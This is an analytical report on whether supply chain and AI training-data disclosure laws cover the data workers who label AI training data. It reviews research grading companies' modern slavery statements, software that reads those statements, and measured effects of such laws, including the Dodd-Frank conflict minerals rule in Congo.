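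A due diligence duty carries a risk that a disclosure duty mostly avoids. Johnston considers the objection that if the law treats exposure to disturbing material as an abuse, developers may remove people from that work, and their models may then produce more harmful text and images. The worry is fair, but developers could instead offer shorter shifts and proper psychological care, which would protect workers without losing their judgments.

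### Coverage through customers

A law that does not cover an AI developer may still apply to its customers. Johnston gives the example of the insurer Allianz, whose employees use a customised version of ChatGPT in their daily work. If ChatGPT is "necessary" for Allianz to provide its services, the German act requires Allianz to examine OpenAI's supply chain. Johnston expects a court to find it necessary, because Allianz says that the tool makes staff significantly more productive. That inference seems weak, because Allianz sold insurance long before ChatGPT existed, and a tool can save a lot of time without being necessary. The argument is stronger for Volkswagen, which has built ChatGPT into its cars, because the model is part of what its customers buy.

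Even so, a carmaker's compliance officer would have to seek information about data workers through OpenAI, a vendor and possibly a subcontractor, with little leverage over any of them. Johnston also points out that the laws often do not specify which company must report on a stage that several share, such as a data centre that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents. Human feedback raises the same problem whenever one company trains a model and others sell products based on it.

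Public purchasing in England offers a more direct route. Since May 2025, regulations have required public bodies that buy goods or services for the health service to assess the risk of slavery in the supply chain and take reasonable steps against it. HSF Kramer explains that buyers can write such steps into contracts, for example by requiring a supplier to investigate further down its own chain and keep records. A hospital trust buying an AI model could ask for these records before it signs, when the developer has most reason to provide them. But because the regulations concern slavery, they give the trust no particular reason to ask how long a rater had to judge medical advice.

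### Rules on AI training data

Laws written for AI avoid many of these problems of scope. California's AB 2013 requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *California's New AI Bill To Require Copyright Disclosure of Training Data* (2025). The law applies wherever the developer is based and has no revenue threshold. It also counts fine-tuning as training, so it applies to sets of human comparisons.

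AB 2013's only requirement on labelling is that a developer describe "the types of labels used". A sentence saying that the data includes preference rankings and safety categories would probably satisfy it. Shen and colleagues list the law's other required disclosures: the number of data points, their sources, any personal or copyrighted material, the use of synthetic data, cleaning and filtering, how and from whom the developer collected the data, and whether it bought or licensed them. "From whom" might lead a developer to name a vendor, but Shen and colleagues treat the identity of vendors as a separate item that no existing rule requires, along with contracts with data providers and details about who labelled the data and what they received for it.

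Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documentation that regulators can request. Shen and colleagues describe the summary as covering the types of data and whether copyright protects any of them. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the documentation must describe "labelling procedures" where relevant. The form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to covering the workers, with an entry for the methods and resources used to annotate data, which presumably include people. A developer could still fill in this entry, which the public would not see, by writing that trained annotators followed written guidelines.

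None of these rules requires a developer to report who did the labelling, which company hired them, what they earned or how much time they had for the work. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of people whose writing, pictures or personal details end up in the data. A Californian bill from 2025, AB 412, would let copyright owners ask a developer which of their works it had used, and sue if it failed to answer. AB 2013 gives data workers no comparable way to find out whose model they helped to train. AB 2013 also may not last. Johnston notes that an American executive order of December 2025 raises the prospect of a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

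The table sets out the position in December 2026. "Working conditions" here means matters such as pay, hours and time limits.

| Law | Does it cover AI developers? | Does it cover vendors? | Are data workers in the supply chain? | Must companies report working conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, supply chains act | Only those that file taxes as retailers or manufacturers | Almost never | No, only tangible goods count | No, only efforts against slavery and trafficking |
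| UK, section 54 | Yes, if large enough and doing business there | Yes, on the same test | Yes | No, all topics are optional |
| Australia | Yes, if large enough and operating there | Yes, on the same test | Yes | Only as risks of modern slavery |
| Canada | Only those that deal in goods | Almost never | No, unless their work counts as producing goods | Only as risks of forced or child labour |
| Germany | Google and Microsoft; not OpenAI or Anthropic on 2025 evidence | Only with 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes, if their work is necessary to the service | In general terms, but the public report is on its way out |
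| Norway | Google and Microsoft; probably not OpenAI or Anthropic | Only with a taxable presence in Norway | Yes | In general terms, and in reply to written requests |
| EU due diligence directive | From July 2029, above €1.5 billion in EU turnover for foreign companies | Only the very largest | Yes | In general terms, with no set figures |
| California, AB 2013 | Yes, if they offer generative AI to Californians | No, unless they also develop such AI | Not applicable; the law concerns datasets | No, only types of labels |
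| EU AI Act | Yes, if they supply models or systems in the EU | No, unless they also develop AI | Not applicable; the law concerns data and models | No, at most labelling methods |

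## What company statements contain

Britain's and Australia's disclosure laws cover large AI developers, and companies in other industries have published statements under these laws for years. Bora and colleagues estimate in *AIMSCheck* that about 80,000 statements exist worldwide. A law can set the topics, but each company decides what to write about them. This was the weakest step in the invented example of 1,000 companies. Researchers have graded enough real statements to show what companies tend to include and leave out.

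### How researchers grade a statement

Researchers turn each topic the law lists into questions that a reader can answer from a company's statement alone, such as whether the company describes its supply chain or explains how it judges whether its measures work. Coders read the statement and score it on each question. In most studies a second person scores or checks the same statement, because people differ over what counts as an answer. Researchers then add up the scores, sometimes giving certain topics more weight.

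A checklist that asks only whether a company mentions its suppliers gives credit for vague promises. An AI developer could earn the point by writing, "We will work with our vendors to ensure fair treatment for every worker." This sentence names no vendor, action or date, so nobody could show that the developer had broken its promise. If the developer instead wrote that it inspected six vendors in March, and that two of them repaid recruitment fees to 41 workers, a reader could ask those vendors or workers whether this happened. Better studies therefore give more points for detail.

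A company's score also depends on how much weight each category carries. The Monash Centre for Financial Studies, an Australian research centre, grades the country's 100 largest listed companies every year. Monash University's *Some big corporate names lead the way in reporting modern slavery risk* describes the first scorecard. The categories on a company's structure and supply chains carried only 25 of the 100 points, because annual reports and websites already contain much of that information. The category on risks carried 30.

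### Early statements in California and Britain

In *Mandated Social Disclosure*, Birkey and colleagues looked at the websites of 105 listed retailers with shops in California. They did this in the first ten days of January 2012, just as the state's act took effect. They scored each company out of ten, giving one point for a general mention of each of the law's five topics or two for more extensive information. At least two researchers scored every item and settled their differences by discussion.

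Of the 105 retailers, 87 had posted a disclosure, and 78 of those covered all five required topics. But 50 of the 87 did not give extensive information on any topic, and only four did so on all five. The average score among the 87 was 5.67, little more than a company would get for mentioning every topic in general terms. Forty-three of them had also left out the homepage link that the law requires.

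Thirty companies wrote at length about certification by their direct suppliers, but only eight about audits and eight about training. Certification is probably the easiest topic to write about, because a company can describe a clause in its contracts, whereas describing its audits invites questions about what they found. Clothing and footwear retailers, which had faced years of criticism over factory conditions, were more likely to post a disclosure and gave more detail. Company size made no significant difference. Birkey and colleagues suspect that managers held back partly because share prices had fallen when the law passed. Their study covers only the first days of the law, and some companies may have added detail later.

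Britain's law did worse at first, even in an industry with well-known labour problems. Voss, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *International supply chains*, searched for the statements of 332 fashion and textile companies with turnover above the £36 million threshold. They found statements from 63 companies for 2016, 117 for 2017 and 118 for 2018. The 2018 count is only 36% of the sample, though it is probably too low because companies often publish late.

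Many of the published statements in the sample broke the law's formal rules. In 2018, 70 companies had a statement with both a signature and a homepage link, about 60% of the companies that published one and 21% of the whole sample. The share among companies that published a statement had hardly changed in three years. Some companies put their statements under headings such as "help" or "legal & cookies", where a customer would be unlikely to look. Others did not update their statements every year or did not make clear which period they covered.

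The statements varied even more in content than in form, and British law allows all of the following approaches. Marks & Spencer referred readers to an interactive map of its supply chain. ASOS, an online clothing retailer, distinguished between goods it resells and everything else it buys, including contracted services, which would cover data work. Hugo Boss described its supply chain in one sentence. Louis Vuitton said its supplier code of conduct was available on request.

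### Australia's first two rounds

Australia made the topics compulsory, so researchers there can measure whether companies cover them. In *Paper Promises?*, Sinclair and Dinshaw graded 102 statements from the first round of reporting. They chose companies that bought from four sectors with well-documented forced labour: garments from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand, and fruit, vegetables and wine from Australia itself. Assessors gave each statement 0, half a point or one point on each of 66 indicators. A second assessor reviewed the scores, and another checked that they were consistent. Because the study covered only high-risk sectors, its percentages do not describe Australian companies in general.

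Only 23% of the companies addressed all six of the mandatory criteria that the study assessed, and the average company addressed 59% of them. Scores on the full set of indicators averaged 37% and ranged from 10% to 83%. Garment companies had the highest average, at 49%, and healthcare companies buying gloves had the lowest, at 30%. As in California, the industry with the longest history of public criticism wrote the most informative statements. Data work has received much less public criticism, so AI developers might score nearer the bottom at first.

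Sinclair and Dinshaw also compared each statement with what journalists, campaigners and official inquiries had already published about the sector. Although 79% of companies described some risk of modern slavery in their supply chains, 52% missed the obvious risks in the sector they bought from. Three quarters of the garment companies that bought from China did not mention the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Unlike a checklist, this comparison would catch an AI developer that wrote about the risks in its laptops and office cleaning but never mentioned outsourced labelling.

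Companies wrote less about topics that were closer to workers' terms of employment. Three quarters had a policy setting out what they expected of suppliers, and 45% reported on-site audits, but only 12% gave any audit findings. Responsible purchasing, such as paying promptly and planning orders realistically, was described by 19%. Only 14% committed to a living wage in their supply chains, and 4% committed to compensating workers in full for harm. Eight of the 102 statements gave details of an allegation or a case of modern slavery and the company's response. Several companies reported that no problems had been raised through their complaints channels, but workers may have been unable or afraid to use them.

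A few companies described the terms of the work in their statements. Kathmandu, an outdoor clothing brand, said that its suppliers could delay or decline an order to avoid overtime, and that its ordering system confirmed a purchase only after both sides had agreed. An AI developer could similarly report whether a vendor may refuse a deadline or ask for more time per task.

In *Broken Promises*, Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues from the same research group graded the 92 available second-year statements from these companies. The share of companies that did not address every mandatory criterion fell from 77% to 66%, and the share that missed obvious risks fell from 52% to 43%. The share with evidence of some effective action rose from 27% to 33%. Most of the improvement was in policies, supplier codes and staff training. Some companies had largely reused the previous year's text.

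Dinshaw and colleagues also listed the commitments in companies' first statements and looked for them in the second. They classed 56% as unfulfilled. This is a useful way to hold companies to vague promises, but the researchers judged fulfilment from the second-year statements, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *New report shows companies failing to act on modern slavery*. A company may have kept a promise without mentioning it, or claimed to have kept one that it broke.

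### Who improves

The statements of Australia's largest listed companies have improved much more. The table compares the first Monash scorecard with the fifth, *Modern Slavery Disclosure Quality Ratings* by Pham, Cui and Ruthbah (December 2025), using figures from Monash University's *More companies produce quality Modern Slavery Statements, with some room for improvement* (2025).

| Grade | Share of reporting requirements addressed | First scorecard (109 statements) | Fifth scorecard (112 statements) |
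|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% or more | 3% | 58% |
| B | 70–80% | 12% | 15% |
| C | 60–70% | 33% | 18% |
| D | 50–60% | 29% | 4% |
| E | 40–50% | 14% | 3% |
| F | Below 40% | 9% | 2% |

Much of the rise came early, with the share of A grades already at 40% in the third scorecard (Penny, 2023, *ASX companies step up modern slavery disclosures*). It happened without any fines, and civil penalties were still only a government plan in July 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *"Red tape": Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry*). The published ranking may have helped, because large companies don't want their rivals to get better grades. But companies also learn from practice and from each other's statements, and the scorecards have no comparison group to separate these causes.

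Statements from the top 100 companies have improved, but the Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Monash's report on modern slavery statements shows improvements* says that the thousands of companies outside this group often publish weaker statements and that many publish none. Among the top 100, utilities, supermarkets and real estate companies score best, and healthcare and information technology companies score worst. The low scores of technology companies are a bad sign for a law aimed at AI developers, although the leading developers are not among these Australian firms.

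It is also unclear how much of the improvement reaches workers. In the first scorecard, 73% of companies reported training on modern slavery, but only 17% gave specific indicators for judging whether their actions worked. The commissioner notes that many companies still report activities instead of measurable results, and questions whether the higher grades reflect real change or "simply just better documentation". *A modern slavery disclosure framework for small businesses* (Tse, 2026) reports that remedies for workers remain a weak point, and that Monash researchers have developed a separate framework for finding gaps in what companies report about complaints and remedies.

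### What compulsory topics change

If making a topic compulsory gets companies to write about it, Australian statements should cover more topics than British ones. *AIMSCheck* provides a rough test. Experts labelled every sentence in 50 statements from each of three countries, Australia, Canada and Britain. The table shows the share of each country's statements with at least one sentence on a given topic.

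| Topic | Australia | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains | 96% | 90% | 75% |
| Risks | 92% | 96% | 55% |
| Measures against the risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remedies | 50% | 82% | 45% |
| How the company judges its measures | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| Approval by the governing body | 98% | 52% | 51% |

In substance, the statements differ most in their coverage of risks. More than nine in ten Australian and Canadian statements describe them, compared with little more than half of British ones. Every company in all three countries wrote something about its own measures, whether or not the law required it, as might be expected since this information makes the company look good.

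A legal requirement alone did not get companies to write about remedies. Australia requires them to do so and Britain only suggests it, yet the two countries' figures are so close that chance could explain the difference in samples this small. Bora and colleagues point out that Canada's figure is much higher because its law includes a further, very specific question about income that families lose through a company's efforts against abuse. Companies seem to find a narrow question harder to skip than a broad heading. For human feedback, this favours asking companies how many seconds a worker has per comparison over asking them to describe working conditions.

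These figures show only whether a statement mentions a topic, so one empty sentence counts as much as three pages of detail. The samples also exclude statements longer than 200 sentences. The British statements come from a voluntary registry, and the companies that use it may be more conscientious than average, so the real gap between Britain and the other two countries could be wider.

### Reading statements by machine

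There are too many statements to label by hand. Bora and colleagues report that WikiRate, a project that collects hand-labelled statements, took more than eight years to assemble 3,500. At that pace, labelling the existing 80,000 would take more than 180 years. Walk Free, an anti-slavery organisation, worked with The Future Society on software for 16,000 British statements and trained it on about 2,400 that WikiRate had labelled. Poor labels limited the results, and the developers concluded that the next attempt needed stricter labelling.

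Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) took up that task in *AIMS.au*, using 5,731 Australian statements from 2019 to 2023, which contain more than 800,000 sentences. They turned the law's requirements into eleven questions, and labellers decided whether each sentence contained information that answered any of them. Labelling sentences is more detailed work than grading a whole statement, but it lets a human reviewer see exactly which words the software relied on.

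The labels are themselves a product of data work. The researchers hired a private annotation company and put modern slavery clauses in the contract, asking for fair pay and proper management of the workers. The workers trained on 20 statements the researchers had already labelled, with question sessions and corrections. For the eight harder questions, two people read each statement independently, and a third corrected the result if the two disagreed too much. Longer statements often took more than 45 minutes, so the team left out those of 15 pages or more at this stage. The whole project took more than a year and a half.

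The researchers measured agreement between pairs of workers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The average was 0.74. Agreement was highest, at 0.86, on how a company had consulted its subsidiaries, and lowest, at 0.58, on what it was doing to reduce risks. Trained readers therefore disagree most about what counts as a measure against slavery, which is arguably the most important question in the statement. When the workers' labels were wrong, it was usually because they had missed relevant text.

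Accuracy, the share of sentences that software labels correctly, is a misleading measure for this task. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 1% of sentences concern approval by the board. Software that answered "no" every time would be right on more than 99% of sentences but miss every relevant one. Researchers instead use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant sentences that the software flags. Suppose a set of statements contains 100 relevant sentences and the software flags 90 sentences, of which 68 are relevant. Precision is 68/90, or 76%, and recall is 68/100, or 68%. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged sentences plus the number of relevant sentences, which here is 136/190, or about 0.72.

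The best model in *AIMS.au* was Llama 3.2, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on the labelled statements. It averaged 0.721 over the eleven questions, while GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that worked from instructions alone, averaged 0.600. Llama's scores varied widely between questions. It scored 0.93 on finding the board's approval but only 0.50 on finding how a company judges whether its measures work.

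In *AIMSCheck*, Bora and colleagues tested whether software trained on Australian statements could also analyse Canadian and British ones. On the nine topics common to the three countries' laws, their best model scored 0.738 for Australia, 0.719 for Canada and 0.686 for Britain. A second expert relabelled 140 samples to check the expert labels behind the British and Canadian scores, and agreed with the first expert at a kappa of 0.776. These results suggest that a regulator could adopt a tool built for another country's law instead of starting again.

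*AIMSCheck* also tries to sort the sentences it finds into actions taken, actions planned and admissions that the company has done nothing. One company wrote in successive sentences that it gave employees no training on forced labour, that employees confirmed their compliance with its code every year, and that it intended to offer training in future. Software that only recognises the topic would count all three as evidence of measures. Readers need these categories separated to tell a promise from an action, but the software separates them badly, with F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.68. The models also confuse a company's structure with its operations and make mistakes on badly converted lists. GPT-4o tends to flag vague text that answers no question, while the trained Llama model misses more relevant text.

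A score or a flag alone gives a reviewer little evidence to use when a company disputes it. The model that Xu and colleagues released in November 2025 is therefore trained to connect each answer to the law's requirements. Experts first write the rules for a topic, for instance that only the governing body can approve a statement. The model then gives its reasoning and a yes or no answer for each sentence. A second model scores how well the reasoning follows the rules, and training rewards the first model for a high score, correct answers and the right format.

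This model averaged 0.639 on Australian statements, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4o with a few worked examples and 0.559 for the same small model without the second model's scores. The plain classifier in *AIMSCheck* reached 0.738, so the explanations came with some loss of accuracy. Five volunteers preferred the model's reasoning to GPT-4o's in 74% of their 270 choices, but only two of them already knew the field. Some of the model's wrong answers also came with confident, orderly explanations. In one case it generated a long argument that the boards of three bus companies had properly approved a joint statement, when the correct label was "no".

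These scores all come from models that are now well behind the best, and a current model would probably read statements more accurately. But on the harder questions, a higher score has limited meaning because trained people do not fully agree on the right answer.

Even with these errors, software is good enough to sort many statements. It can pick out those with no signature or no description of risks, collect every promise so that someone can check on it the following year, and show a reviewer the few sentences that matter in each statement (the average statement in *AIMS.au* has 141 sentences). Both *AIMSCheck* and the rule-based model leave the final decision to a person, and a regulator should do the same before it accuses a company of breaking the law.

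Software cannot verify that anything in a statement happened, or that it would help anyone if it did. As an example of their model's success, Xu and colleagues cite a company's statement that its compliance officers investigate violations of its code and decide on disciplinary action, which can include dismissal. The model classed this as a description of remedies, which matched the correct label. But firing the person responsible does not get an exploited worker any unpaid wages. Sinclair and Dinshaw complain that companies treat correcting a supplier's breach as a remedy for the people harmed.

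### Does a poor statement mean poor practice?

Every study described here grades the text of company statements, not conditions in workplaces. Sinclair and Dinshaw did not check whether companies had taken the actions they described, and Monash University notes that its grades do not assess a company's actual risk. A developer could invent the six vendor inspections and the 41 repaid workers and still receive full marks from a human coder or a machine.

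Some evidence suggests that statements give a distorted picture. Monash University's *Driving Improvements in Modern Slavery Reporting* compares what companies in Australia's top 300 wrote about the risks in their own operations with ratings by ISS ESG, which assesses companies for investors. The two differed significantly, and professional services companies were especially likely to overlook such risks. An outside rating is not an inspection, but the comparison suggests that service companies tend to think of slavery as a problem of factories and farms.

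Defenders of content studies can reply that poor text is a sign of poor practice. A company that had inspected its suppliers and repaid its workers would have every reason to say so, so a company that doesn't mention these steps probably hasn't taken them. This is a good argument, though a limited one. A garment company that had seriously examined its Chinese suppliers would very probably mention Uyghur forced labour. The first Monash scorecard also found that companies with good statements tended to have a history of sustained work on human rights.

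But a statement also reflects the company's resources and the legal advice it receives. In that scorecard, larger companies tended to score better, and they can afford specialist staff and consultants. Lawyers may advise a company to leave out a case of abuse that it found and put right. A large vendor might publish a longer and more polished statement than a smaller competitor that pays its workers well, even if the large vendor's conditions are worse.

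An example with invented figures shows how much a statement's grade can reveal about a company's actions. Suppose that 40 out of 100 companies take effective action and 32 of them write good statements. Of the 60 that do little, 30 also write good statements. A poor statement would then lower the chance that a company is taking effective action from 40% to 21% (8 of 38), which is a real warning. A good statement would raise it only to 52% (32 of 62).

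If the 60 companies that do little learn to write better, and 48 of them produce good statements, the chance that a company is acting is 40% whether its statement is good or poor. The grade then gives no information about whether the company is acting. Something like this could be happening among Australia's largest companies, where more than half now get an A, and a language model can help any company fill in a checklist fluently. Grades would stay informative for longer if they depended on facts that are hard to report without doing the work, such as audit findings, repaid fees or the time allowed for each task. Someone would still have to check those facts against workplace records.

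## Measured effects of disclosure laws

Researchers have studied whether disclosure laws change anything at companies' suppliers by using records other than disclosure statements, such as suppliers' labour violations, takeovers, share prices, household purchases and, in one case, counts of battles. Most of this work concerns two American laws from 2010, California's supply chains act and the federal rule on conflict minerals. Suppliers to companies covered by the Californian act seem to have improved. Many buyers responded to the minerals rule by leaving eastern Congo, and most studies find that violence around gold mines there then increased.

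### Comparing companies inside and outside a law

Suppose suppliers to companies covered by a new disclosure law score 50 out of 100 for their treatment of workers before the law takes effect, and 58 a few years later. The law may not have caused the whole increase. When the Rana Plaza factory complex in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, for instance, clothing companies everywhere had reason to check their suppliers, whether or not a law covered them. Difference-in-differences removes such shared changes by subtracting the change in scores among suppliers to similar companies that the law doesn't cover, as in this table of invented scores.

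| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to covered companies | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Suppliers to similar companies not covered | 48 | 53 | +5 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | +3 |

The groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that without the law they would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check that the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. This makes the assumption more believable, but it can't rule out a later event that affected only one group.

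It is hard to sort companies into covered and comparison groups because California's act applies to any large retailer or manufacturer that does business in the state, and there is no public register of them. Guoman She, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022), counted a company as covered if its headquarters or legal seat was in California, or if the state accounted for more than a fifth of its factories or of the places named in key parts of its annual report. Yu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration*, used nearly the same test. A retailer from another state with dozens of Californian shops would therefore usually fall into the comparison group even though the law applies to it, which should make the law's effect look smaller than it is. Overstating the effect is a greater worry, because about 230 of Yu's 282 covered companies had their headquarters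 in California, and anything else that happened to Californian companies after 2010 could look like an effect of the law.

### Better suppliers, or different ones

According to HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders*, a summary of She's study, covered companies' suppliers improved their human rights performance by 15% and committed fewer labour-law violations. The companies did more to check and discipline suppliers, and some dropped bad suppliers or took on good ones. These changes occurred even though the law requires no checks and carries no fines. Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, a research brief that appears to describe the same study, gives the sample as 1,500 companies with nearly 10,000 yearly observations from 2005 to 2016.

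The effects were stronger at companies that campaign groups monitored or that had more socially minded institutional investors. They were also stronger where suppliers were in countries with a high risk of labour abuse and, as She notes, where the law did more to make companies' information comparable. This pattern makes a coincidence less likely, because there is no obvious reason why a general boom in California would especially help the suppliers of companies on a campaign group's list. It also suggests that the companies acted because they expected somebody to read what they published.

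The 15% figure is hard to interpret because it describes supplier companies, and HKU Business School gives no scale for converting it into wages, hours or numbers of people. If the score draws on what suppliers publish about themselves, as many ratings of corporate responsibility do, better reporting alone could raise it. The fall in violations is stronger evidence because suppliers have less control over it. But a violation counts only if somebody records it, and workers hired informally through an agency, or who fear losing their jobs, may never complain.

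A company can also raise its average supplier score by changing suppliers, without improving any workplace. Suppose its five suppliers score 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, for an average of 50. If it drops the lowest-scoring one, the average rises 15% to 57.5, although conditions at the other four are unchanged and the fifth has lost a customer. HKU Business School does not separate the improvement that came from suppliers changing their conduct from the improvement that came from companies switching suppliers.

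Researchers could settle some of this by asking the workers, but few have. Modern Slavery PEC's *Measuring impacts of supply chain regulation on rightsholders* describes the same lack of evidence about due diligence laws and import bans. One reason it gives is that researchers sometimes cannot speak to the people affected.

### Buying the supplier

A company that is held responsible for its suppliers can also buy them. Yu studied 2,615 American manufacturers and retailers from 2008 to 2014 and looked for vertical acquisitions, in which a company buys another at a different stage of production. A takeover counted as vertical if the two companies were in different industries and one industry used at least one cent of the other's output to make a dollar's worth of its own. About 16% of takeovers in the sample were vertical.

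In an average year, 3.0% of the companies made a vertical acquisition. After the act passed, the likelihood of making one rose by 1.4 percentage points more at covered companies than at the others, a difference equal to almost half the average rate. Most of the extra acquisitions were of companies in supplying industries. Covered companies also ended up with fewer suppliers and outsourced less of their production. Yu found no similar difference in other kinds of acquisition, which a general Californian boom should also have increased.

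The effect was concentrated in companies with consumer brands, a high risk of lawsuits, or attention from campaign groups and socially responsible investors. In 2015, for example, a shopper sued Costco, alleging that the retailer knew of slave labour in the supply chain for its Thai prawns and had not told customers.

If AI developers reacted the same way, they would employ data workers themselves or buy vendors. Direct employment could help both the workers and the data. One company would have all the records of pay, time limits and error rates. The researchers who design a task could also talk to the people who do it and learn, for example, that forty seconds is too short for a question about warfarin. But a developer that employs its own raters would probably hire fewer of them, at higher wages, in countries where it already has offices. The freelancers it no longer needed would lose their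 income.

Buying a vendor might change very little, since the new owner could keep the same platform, local agencies and deadlines. Under a law that covers only suppliers, as California's does, the owner could even have less to disclose after the purchase. The British and Australian laws avoid this problem by also covering a company's own operations.

### How investors and shoppers react

Researchers use event studies to see how investors respond to news such as the passing of a law. These studies compare a share's return over a few days with the market's return over the same days, and the difference is called the abnormal return.

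*Mandated Social Disclosure* applied this method to the same 105 retailers whose early Californian statements it graded. It measured three-day returns around 30 August 2010, when the state Senate passed the bill, and 30 September, when the governor signed it. Over the two periods combined, the retailers' shares trailed the market by 2.29 percentage points. Clothing and footwear retailers trailed it by 3.22 points, compared with 1.44 for the rest. Yu also found a negative reaction among covered companies. But other news about retailing on those days could explain part of the drop, since every company in the sample had the same event dates.

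In Britain, *Shareholder wealth effects of modern slavery regulation* (Cousins, Dutordoir and colleagues, 2019) examined 357 listed companies and eight events leading up to the Modern Slavery Act, using a method that allows for companies sharing the same event dates. It found no significant share price reaction on average. Shares in companies with a good record on labour standards did better than shares in those with a poor one. Companies with good records in high-risk industries did best, perhaps because investors expected them to gain an advantage over their rivals.

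Both results are weak evidence of the laws' effects on workers. Californian investors may have expected companies to spend money on better suppliers, or only on lawyers. British investors may have expected a law with optional topics to change nothing, or its costs and benefits to cancel out.

The evidence on ordinary shoppers is more discouraging. In a series of experiments, Chilton and Sarfaty (2017) showed supply chain disclosures to a nationally representative sample. People rated disclosures that reported little due diligence almost as highly as those that reported a lot. Chilton and Sarfaty argue that this is partly because such disclosures describe companies instead of products and contain only weak clues about workers' conditions. Risks also vary so much between industries that the same sentence can be reassuring from one company and alarming from another.

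Even shoppers who understand the information may not act on it for long. An experiment described by Chicago Booth gave American households information from companies' reports and then tracked what they bought. In the two weeks after households viewed a company's report on its environmental, social and governance record, their purchases of the company's product rose by 1.2%. Information about social activities alone raised purchases by 0.3%. Both effects had disappeared by the third or fourth week. The experiment used favourable information. News of abuse might have had more effect, but few supply chain statements contain such news.

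Shoppers reading corporate websites therefore probably did not cause the improvement She found. Campaign groups, large investors and the threat of lawsuits are better explanations. An early version of the study found that companies doing more due diligence gained market share, but those gains may have come from corporate and other professional buyers, who also read disclosures and have their own reputations to protect.

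### When buyers leave

The conflict minerals rule, Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, is the best test of whether a disclosure law can harm the people it is meant to help. Congress passed it in July 2010, and it covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Listed companies must report whether any of these minerals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country. If the minerals may have come from there, the company must try to trace them and find out whether armed groups profited. The law does not ban the minerals, and the first reports were not due until 2014.

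Many companies left long before then. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) explain in *More legislation, more violence?* that tracing minerals was expensive and uncertain, while Congo supplied only a tiny share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, so it was easier to buy elsewhere. In 2011 two electronics industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, Microsoft and Nokia, began buying only from smelters that could prove their minerals had not funded the conflict. A Malaysian smelting company that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin then withdrew. Congo's government had also banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011.

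Up to 16% of Congo's population depends on artisanal mining, which is mostly manual. Researchers broadly agree that living conditions in mining communities worsened immediately, though the evidence on incomes is indirect. Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore dropped sharply. Satellite images showed forest clearance slowing around the mines producing these ores but not around gold mines. Chinese buyers, whom the law did not cover, kept buying at a large discount. Parker, Foltz and Elsea found that infant deaths rose in villages near the affected mines. eCALS's *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, a university account of their work, describes effects on both violence and health.

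The law was meant to reduce violence by cutting off armed groups' income. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, explain why it might increase violence instead. An armed group that controls a productive mine can tax it month after month, so it has a reason to let the miners work. Once the mine stops paying, the group may gain more by looting villages or fighting for a gold mine. Gold is easy to smuggle, so losing legal buyers matters less.

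Parker and Vadheim tested this with data on 659 mining sites, comparing areas the policy targeted with other parts of eastern Congo before and after 2010. Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 sites and three more years of data. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 2022.

Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared them in three ways at once: before and after reporting began, inside and outside the countries that the rule names, and with and without mines. Comparing mining areas with other areas of the same country removes the effect of a war that affects both.

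| Study | Years of data | Date used for the start of the law | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | 2010 | Looting at least 143% more likely; battles shifted towards gold mines |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | 2010 | With an average number of gold mines, battles up 44%, looting up 51%, violence against civilians up 28% |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 2014 | Conflicts down about 35% in mining regions; in eastern Congo, down near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, with weak evidence of a rise near gold mines |
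| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | 2010 | With an average number of gold mines, violent events 69% more likely; no consistent effect near the other mines |

The main dispute is about when the law began to have an effect. Rockmore and colleagues object that the data of Baik and colleagues start in 2010, after the law had already changed behaviour, so their "before" period includes the harm. Baik and colleagues anticipate this objection and say they are measuring something else, the added effect of the reports themselves. Both could be right if the sudden withdrawal of 2010 and 2011 increased violence and later efforts to certify minerals reduced some of it. Violence could then be higher than in 2009 but lower than in 2013. However, Rockmore and colleagues see no visible change in 2014 in their own figures for eastern Congo.

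Better record-keeping might also explain some of the rise. A new local monitoring project was the only source for 6% of recorded violent events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38% in 2018. When Rockmore and colleagues left out the events that only this project had reported, the effect near gold mines hardly changed.

The effects of the American law are hard to separate from those of the Congolese government's mining ban, because the areas that these studies treat as most exposed to the law are largely the ones where mining was banned. Rockmore and colleagues regard the ban as a reaction to the law, but some scholars cited by Stoop and colleagues think that the government mainly wanted control over unlicensed miners. The three studies that date the law from 2010 also use similar models and much of the same data, so they do not confirm one another independently. Violence near gold mines still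 most likely increased, since even Baik and colleagues find some sign of it, but the exact percentages are less certain.

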